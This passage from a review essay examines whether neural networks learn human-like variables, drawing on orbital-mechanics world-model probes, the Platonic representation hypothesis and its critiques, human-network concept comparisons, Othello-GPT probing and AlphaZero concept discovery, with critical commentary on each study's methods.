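To find out whether the network had also learned Newton's variables, the researchers devised the *inductive bias probe*. It rests on the idea that the way a learner generalizes from a few examples reveals which variables it relies on. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate set of variables. Here these were the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the Newtonian state.
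2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on those variables. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 examples, and the answers in each were a different weighted sum of the state variables.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means continuing its training on the new answers.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. For each pair of inputs x_i and x_j, average (m_D(x_i) − m_D(x_j))² over the data sets, where m_D is the copy trained on data set D.
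5. Repeat this with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

If the network generalized based on the Newtonian state, it would give similar answers to two inputs whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. Vafa and colleagues found similar weaknesses in networks trained on the board game Othello.

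They also tested one Newtonian quantity directly. They fine-tuned the network on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the correct force vector at 1% of the positions, and its forces for the remaining positions were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They summarized its predictions by symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of systems, which they call galaxies, the search returned five different formulas. Two of them were

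F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The oracle in this test estimated each force from the two most similar states with known forces. Symbolic regression on its estimates returned Newton's law for all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions and the samples were drawn at random from one test set. A simpler explanation may be that the predictions follow no short formula, so each search fitted chance patterns in its own sample.

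The comparison with the oracle was also arguably unfair, because the oracle received the planet's mass, m₁. The network could not work out m₁ from the positions, since a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. For the symbolic regression test, the researchers reduced this problem by including two correct forces from every test system in the training data. Within one system, only distance changes the strength of the force. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better, and its formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

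A more serious problem is that the tasks are simple only in Newton's variables. When a system has finitely many states, the probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so the way the states are encoded doesn't affect the result. But the orbital version uses weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities, which are complicated functions of Kepler's variables, so a network with a perfect Keplerian model might need far more than 100 examples to learn them. Failing the probe is good evidence that the network doesn't readily use Newton's variables, but the network could still have a compact model in other variables.

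Kepler's variables could be considered the true ones here, because the simulation drew the size and eccentricity of each orbit at random and then solved Kepler's equation to get the positions. In causal representation learning, success usually means recovering the factors that generated the data, so a network that stored ellipses would have succeeded.

### How coordinate bins damaged the map

Vafa and colleagues gave their network positions as labels rather than as numbers. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), and gave each bin its own list of 768 numbers. These lists started out random, so neighbouring bins at first had no more in common than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins lie side by side.

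Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, measured how well it had done so. The weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best matched the coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. Over the whole range, that means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way looked like a fuzzy cloud.

They call this a "deal breaker" for world models, because a network cannot calculate the force without knowing the distance. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have held them accurately in some form. They acknowledge that this form might be nonlinear. The test shows only that the map is hard to read from the network's first layer.

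In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training positions D. They found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33/D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. The benefit of more data shrank at larger scales, so training for longer would be an inefficient way to improve the map.

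### A context of two steps or a hundred

Liu and colleagues made three changes to the design:

1. **Continuous coordinates.** The network received and predicted the coordinates as numbers, so it no longer had to learn which positions are close together.
2. **Noisy contexts.** During training they added random errors to the past positions. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates but got better results with bins. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Training on noisy positions makes the network correct such errors. With well-chosen settings, continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data tested.
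3. **A short context.** They varied the number of past positions that the network could use, because Newton's method needs only two.

The first two changes were not enough to produce precise forces. The researchers tested for each set of variables with linear probes, which estimate a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. For Kepler's description, the targets were the ellipse's two axes and a vector encoding its direction and eccentricity. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

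| Context | Force | Ellipse parameters | Long-horizon prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.999 | 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

As the context grew from 2 steps to 100, the network gradually became more Keplerian and less Newtonian. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions to ellipse fitting being less sensitive to noise. This is plausible because if two positions each have a random error of size σ, extending the line between them by ten steps gives an error of about 15σ, while fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out much of the noise.

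But the two networks differed in how much data they received as well as in their variables. A Newtonian method could also use 100 positions to estimate the present position and velocity more precisely. So the experiment doesn't show that Kepler's variables predict better than Newton's from the same information. Still, someone who chose between these networks by their predictions would have picked the one with the less readable forces.

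It is also unclear how much the two-step network relies on the force. In Newton's method, the force is roughly a weighted sum of the next position and the last two. The force will therefore be fairly easy to read from any network that predicts the next position accurately and still holds the last two, even if the network never uses force as a separate quantity. Settling this would require changing the internal numbers that represent the force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly. Liu and colleagues also did not report running the inductive bias probe on their networks, so their results don't show whether the two-step network would pass it.

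Their simulated data were simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. Each orbit had a single planet, the star's mass never varied and the time step was always the same. They regard their three changes as general assumptions about the world rather than physics built in by hand, and the first two fit that description. The third, a short context length, is a reasonable guess about nature, but they knew to try two steps because they knew Newton's law, which the network was supposed to find.

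### Did fine-tuning destroy the forces?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the force test in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment and evaluated the network on 50 test sets that differed from its training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
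|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The force was much easier to read from the unchanged network than from the input. Linear probes worked best in a late layer, which is another reason to doubt that a poor map in the first layer is fatal.

Internò and colleagues trace the damage to the deeper layers. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most were less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but their correlation with mass was unaffected. They blame narrow data, since every star in the fine-tuning set had the same mass. This may well explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of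 systems whose stars varied widely in mass. Internò and colleagues also call the change "erasure", although the correlations with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15.

A linear readout with a correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in the force, so that correlation doesn't mean the network had learned Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Internò and colleagues accept that the formula is only an approximation.

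The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can contain approximate information about forces and still not use it when it learns a new task from a few examples. People who want to read variables out of a finished model will care more that the information is there, while people who expect the model to apply those variables in new tasks will care more that it can go unused.

All these tests can find only the variables the researchers thought of. Vafa and colleagues have to postulate a world model before they can test for it, and Liu and colleagues had to know about ellipses and forces before they could look for them. Both groups acknowledge this. If a network used some third description of an orbit, the probes would return middling scores for the two familiar ones and would not reveal what the third was.

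### Building in the laws of motion

An earlier experiment got much closer to Newton by giving the network less freedom. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used NASA data on 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained the network on 30 years of positions and tested it on the next three years.

Their model was a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For bodies i and j, a small neural network turns the displacement between them into a vector e_ij. Each body also has one adjustable number, v_i. The model then predicts the acceleration

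a_i = (1/v_i) Σ_j e_ij, with e_ij = −e_ji.

Dividing by v_i imposes Newton's second law, and the equal and opposite vectors impose his third. Under these constraints, v_i and e_ij can hardly act as anything but mass and force. For example, if two bodies pull only on each other, v_i/v_j has to equal |a_j|/|a_i|, the inverse ratio of their accelerations. Multiplying every v_i and every e_ij by the same constant would leave the accelerations unchanged, so the researchers fixed the Sun's v_i at 1.

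The learned masses were off by about 9% on average. Symbolic regression then tried more than 100 million formulas for the force, and Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When the researchers replaced the neural network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it is hard to estimate unless the body noticeably pulls on something else.

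The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from. But both already described the motion in terms of masses and forces, so the result supports a preference for short formulas once those variables are in place. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy would lead a network to those variables.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that, besides the two laws of motion, they supplied the assumption of spherical symmetry, spherical coordinates and logarithmic units. They argue that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions. The law of gravitation was a real result, because nothing in the design required the force to fall with the square of the distance. But the masses and forces were recognizable because people had included a place for each in the design.

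### What a push would change

Researchers using broadly similar data have thus obtained networks with nonsensical force laws, readable ellipses or readable forces, depending on how they designed and tested the networks. Accurate prediction did not guarantee that a network would learn the forces, probably because an undisturbed planet stays on the same ellipse, so Kepler's variables are enough to predict its motion.

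Suppose instead that a planet circles its star at distance 1 and speed 1, again in units where G times the star's mass is 1, and its speed suddenly rises by 10%. In Newton's description, only the velocity changes at that moment. The force stays the same because the planet has not yet moved. In Kepler's description, the semi-major axis jumps from 1 to 1.27 and the eccentricity from 0 to 0.21. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from two different orbits, and might make errors until the old points had left its context. A network that uses only the last two positions should recover almost at once.

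Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs mechanistic laws like Newton's to generalize far beyond its training data, but they did not test this with disturbed orbits. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a design that could help, with paired sets of test orbits that differ in one parameter and share all other random draws. Some of its comparisons between models also hold the encoding of positions fixed. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that such changes matter in training too, since it shows that a system must learn a causal model to perform well when conditions change. The simulated planets in the Vafa and Liu studies were never pushed, so nothing in the models' training favoured variables that would help predict the effect of a push.

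## Whether separately trained networks agree with each other and with people

The networks trained on planetary orbits learned different variables depending on how researchers had designed them. But each had one narrow task, and some researchers expect such differences to fade as networks grow and learn from more varied data. If separately trained networks came to represent the world in the same way, the reason might be that one description fits the world best, and people may have found it too.

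### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as the networks see only images and texts.

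They suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks should narrow the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Their main measure is the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. They took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions, fed the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language network, and recorded the list of numbers each network computed for each item. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar lists. They then found the ten other captions with lists most similar to that of the picture's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten pictures. The score is the average share that matched. It is 1 for identical representations and about 0.01 for unrelated ones, since 10/1,023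 of the neighbours would match by chance.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Language networks that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks. But the highest score between language and vision was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict how a scene will change. It reports some convergence, but the limits depend on the architecture.

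### Why shared neighbours do not mean shared variables

Even a perfect score would not show that two networks use the same variables. Suppose the two-room house has a kitchen at 20 degrees and a bedroom at 18 on one evening, and 23 and 14 on another. In the household's description, the evenings differ by 3 and −4, so the distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. For the machine that stores (k + b)/√2 and (k − b)/√2, they differ by −0.71 and 4.95, and the distance is again 5. This change of variables preserves every distance, so each evening has the same neighbours in both descriptions and the score is 1, although the machine has no variable for either room.

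Two networks can also score badly even though they have the same variables. If one stores the kitchen temperature on a scale a hundred times larger, its nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on that temperature. In causal representation learning, rescaling a variable counts as a harmless change.

The theory behind the hypothesis has the same limit. Huh and colleagues imagine a world of discrete events that every kind of observation records without loss. They consider a learner that has to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from those that do not. Under mild conditions, such a learner ends up with

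⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log[P(a | b)/P(a)] + constant,

where f(a) is its list of numbers for observation a, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b. If forks make up 2% of all observations but half of those near a knife, the ratio is 25 and its logarithm is about 3.2. Photographs and written records of the same events have the same co-occurrences, so learners trained on either should arrive at the same dot products.

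But rotating all the lists of numbers together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the result does not determine the individual variables. Co-occurrence is also symmetric, so the number for rain and umbrellas would be the same whichever one caused the other.

### Scores recalculated with shuffled captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways a network's size can inflate its similarity scores. First, larger networks compute more numbers for each item, which causes many similarity measures to give unrelated networks a score above zero. Second, larger networks have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

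To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and recalculate the best match. They repeat this many times and take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, if s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.125.

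Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Linear CKA, a popular measure, compares the similarities among all the items at once. After calibration, its correlation with the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical criticism that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. The shuffling test makes it unlikely that chance explains the shared neighbours, but it cannot show what the networks' numbers represent.

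You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them, so comparing the two measures changes two things at once. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all the items into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that the two networks' trees share. After calibration, this agreement also generally grew with network size, so they argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

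Their measure is arguably less global than it sounds. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Their other main finding, that agreement weakens when distances have to match, depends on how strict the test is. A shared link counts in proportion to exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)|/τ), where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling and τ here sets the strictness. At the setting they call moderate, τ = 0.01, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts less than a ten-thousandth as much as a perfect match. Two networks could therefore have very similar geometry and still fail the test.

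### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

The original test was coarse, because ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be whatever other vehicles are available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In a large collection, a vision network may find cars in the same pose, while a language network finds captions that name the same model of car.

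The score between a language network and a vision network fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million. When both networks processed text, or both processed images, the score stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. This is good evidence that the drop reflects a difference between vision and language networks and not just the size of the collection. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between language and vision was stable across collection sizes.

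A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues give a factor of about 800, which seems to be based on a collection of one million. They reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. That is a fair answer to the claim that networks are converging on one representation, but it doesn't rule out partial agreement.

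They also checked whether the 2024 trend had continued. Recent language networks that outperform older ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge agree with vision networks less than the trend predicted. When performance is measured on benchmarks closer to predicting the next word, the trend partly continues.

Missing information in the captions does not fully explain the gap. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language networks only up to 100–250 words, and agreement levelled off well below that between two vision networks. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their own results fits this conclusion less well, because the networks agreed on the details almost as much as on the broad structure. As a percentage of the agreement between vision networks, agreement between vision and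 language networks was 77–85% for pictures within a category and about 84% for the averages of whole categories.

### Picking the odd one out

Networks could agree with each other and still differ from people. Most direct comparisons between networks and people use a task in which a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that even the best possible predictor would be right only about 67% of the time, because people often disagree.

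Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They collected 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects and summarized each system's choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. The dimensions were similar but not identical to human ones. In another study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), similarities computed from the language model LLaMA3-70B predicted human choices, but not as accurately as disagreement among people would allow.

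Vision networks rely on different properties from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people's THINGS choices with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier, on 24,102 pictures of the same objects. They needed 68 dimensions to describe the human choices and 70 for the network's. Two raters judged that most human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. A larger share of the network's dimensions were visual, such as round or green, or mixed the two. Four other vision networks showed the same visual bias. VGG-16's dimensions often looked familiar, but when compared directly they only approximated the human ones.

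The method helped make these dimensions readable. Similarities alone would fit equally well under any rotation of the dimensions. Mahner and colleagues required each object to be described by only a few dimensions, with no negative values, which rules out most rotations. They applied the same rule to people and to the network, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that the network computes with those dimensions.

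A language model may also lack a single stable set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the similarities between items from lists of their features, direct ratings, and choices about which of two items is more like a third. The three methods gave much the same structure for people but agreed less for the language models of the time.

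People's similarity judgments can be used to train networks as well as test them. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) fitted a teacher network to the THINGS choices, used it to simulate human choices about many more images, and trained other vision networks on the simulated choices. They then collected new human judgments about broad categories, fine distinctions within categories and the boundaries between them. The retrained networks matched people better and were more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of images. Human-like structure can therefore be added to a vision network without making it less useful, but the size of the improvement suggests that ordinary training had left out much of this structure.

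*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' representations with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Clusters of items in the models' representations matched the human categories well above chance. But the models captured much less of the differences people see within a category, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

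Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by how much information it takes to record an item's group and how much the items within a group differ. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories, and the researchers infer that language models favour compression while people keep distinctions that are useful in context. The score is somewhat biased towards the models because it measures differences between items using the models' own numerical representations. Still, the models only weakly match people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category, which suggests that models and people differ in how finely they distinguish items.

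### Patterns in images that people cannot see

An older experiment suggests that an accurate network may rely on quantities people have no name for. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) took small photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs, and altered each one very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class. They then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat".

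Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned to recognize cats from faint patterns that people do not notice but that accompany cats in ordinary photographs. They call these patterns *non-robust features*, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. These features predict the label but do not cause it, since adding the cat pattern to a photograph of a dog does not turn the dog into a cat.

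Later work has narrowed the conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed altered images that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some of these errors have a different cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness for networks trained without labels, for example to fill in missing parts of an image. That fits the idea that fewer representations work for broader tasks. Image classifiers can clearly use patterns that people cannot see, but it is less clear how much a network trained for many purposes would depend on them.

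### Would networks agree without human photographs and text?

Nearly all of these networks learned from pictures that people took and words that people wrote. People photograph things they have names for, at a human scale and in visible light, and write captions about what they find worth mentioning. Networks may therefore agree because their data already reflect human choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different kinds of data lead to shared structure, but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

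Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that shared data are not enough to produce agreement. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same images are compatible with infinitely many representations, so networks that agree must also have similar inductive biases. The reason a system's concepts resemble human ones may not matter much if the system keeps learning from human data, but it matters a great deal if the system learns from its own sensors.

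Models trained on scientific data offer a partial test of whether separately trained networks agree. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and others as a set of atoms in space. Their similarity, measured by which inputs each model represents as close neighbours, was still higher than the best values for language and vision. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more similar its representations were to those of the most accurate model.

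On familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar molecules, almost all the models performed poorly and stored nearly the same limited information, so agreement alone doesn't show that models are accurate. The models also needed similar numbers of dimensions for the same data, but this is weak evidence that they used the same variables. Repeated runs of the Columbia system on a pendulum found the same number of variables but not the same variables. Both the strings and the sets of atoms identify each atom by its chemical element, so the input already includes chemists' variables and is not raw measurements.

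*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven families of networks on images of galaxies and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The better a linear probe could recover a galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation from the networks, the more the networks agreed on which galaxies they represented as similar. This held even when one network was given images and the other spectra. Removing the directions that encode these three properties reduced agreement in all 21 pairs of networks tested, whereas removing random directions did not reduce it. So at least some of the shared structure concerns quantities that astronomers recognize.

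However, most of these networks had learned mainly from ordinary photographs or text, so the study does not remove the influence of human data. One family, DINOv3, showed the opposite trend with size, and Borrell and colleagues left it out of most later tests. A cleaner test would train separate networks only on measurements from different instruments, of objects that nobody had chosen for being interesting, and compare them with each other and with networks trained on photographs. Agreement across these kinds of data would be strong evidence against the idea that networks agree because they share training data, while agreement only within each kind would make that idea much more plausible.

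Even that test would not show that the networks had found causal variables. In the galaxy study, the direction that encodes mass is consistently correlated with the direction for distance. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of telescopes, which detect a very distant galaxy only if it is bright and therefore usually massive. The networks share a correlation that comes from how people observe galaxies, and changing a galaxy's distance would not change its mass.

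## Reading variables out of networks trained on Othello, chess and language

A similarity score can show that two networks arrange galaxies or photographs the same way, but not which variables either network uses. To find those variables, researchers have to try to read them from a single network's internal numbers. Board games are a convenient place to start, because everyone agrees on the true state of the game.

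### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as "A4", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when the training games excluded one of the four possible opening moves.

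Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear form.

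They also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted its internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions for the next move with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

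In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same network. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so they used probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer. Guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game would be right about 62% of the time.

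| Variables | Type of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The linear probe for colours fails because colour is the product of two other variables. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and s be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then c = ms. If both kinds of disc are equally common on both players' turns, c is uncorrelated with m and with s, and the best linear estimate of c from the two is a constant. The probe can still tell which squares are empty, which probably explains most of its advantage over guessing.

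Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white, and back. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that most people picture the board in black and white. But a player easily understands "mine" and "yours" once someone has suggested them, so the mismatch is mild. It mainly shows how the researchers' choice of variables affected what they found. Li and colleagues looked for the obvious human variables and the code seemed complicated, when a small change in the question would have revealed a simple one. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and add that the network's representation was perfectly sensible in hindsight.

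The simpler variables also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner just by adding a fixed direction to the network's internal numbers. Its predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position.

Their other findings fit the idea of an internal board less well. Othello-GPT also linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped, which is a fact about the change between two boards rather than about either one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the accepted account, in which the network first updates its board and then computes the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. The network may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where nearly every empty square is a legal move. Changing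 the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

Nanda and colleagues also give an example where it is unclear what the simple variable would be. In it, a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone thinking in terms of distance would call this representation non-linear, but someone thinking in terms of Newton's formula, which uses the squared distance, would call it linear.

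### Boards that allow the same moves

A probe shows that a network contains information about the board. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They used the inductive bias probe they had applied to planetary orbits, this time with small tasks that each gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. A network that relies on the board should give unrelated answers to two different boards, which would score 1 on the researchers' scale. A score of 0 means that the network treats different boards alike.

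The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The other four types of network tested also scored higher on the first kind of pair, by a statistically significant margin. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its boards contained mistakes but often had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards.

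These results suggest that the network represents boards more coarsely than a person would, merging some that a person would keep apart. Its training somewhat favors this, because only the legal moves affect the next prediction. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, but a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves each time, so it doesn't need to carry every detail forward.

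The gap may instead arise because boards that allow the same moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, such as how many discs they hold and whose turn it is. A network might confuse similar boards without giving legal moves any special weight. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to judge which colour had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an otherwise identical one without that training. This suggests that the network can use the board in a new task, even if it doesn't rely on it after 100 examples with random labels.

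### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

Othello-GPT's variables were close to human ones, but there are few plausible ways to describe an Othello position. Chess positions can be described in more ways, because players have developed a large vocabulary of strategic ideas. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is some evidence that a learner can arrive at people's concepts without human data, at least when it faces the same problem under the same rules.

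In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers searched for the sparsest direction along which AlphaZero's preferred continuation scored higher than inferior ones at each step. Such a direction might represent the goal of the preferred continuation.

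To get beyond ideas that every strong player knows, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
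2. **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1%.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The second filter measures novelty only indirectly, because grandmasters can understand a plan they rarely play.

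Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

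| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to eleven puzzles imply an error of at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gain.

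It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this. The researchers made that comparison only for the student network, which learned much faster from positions chosen to illustrate the concept than from unrelated ones.

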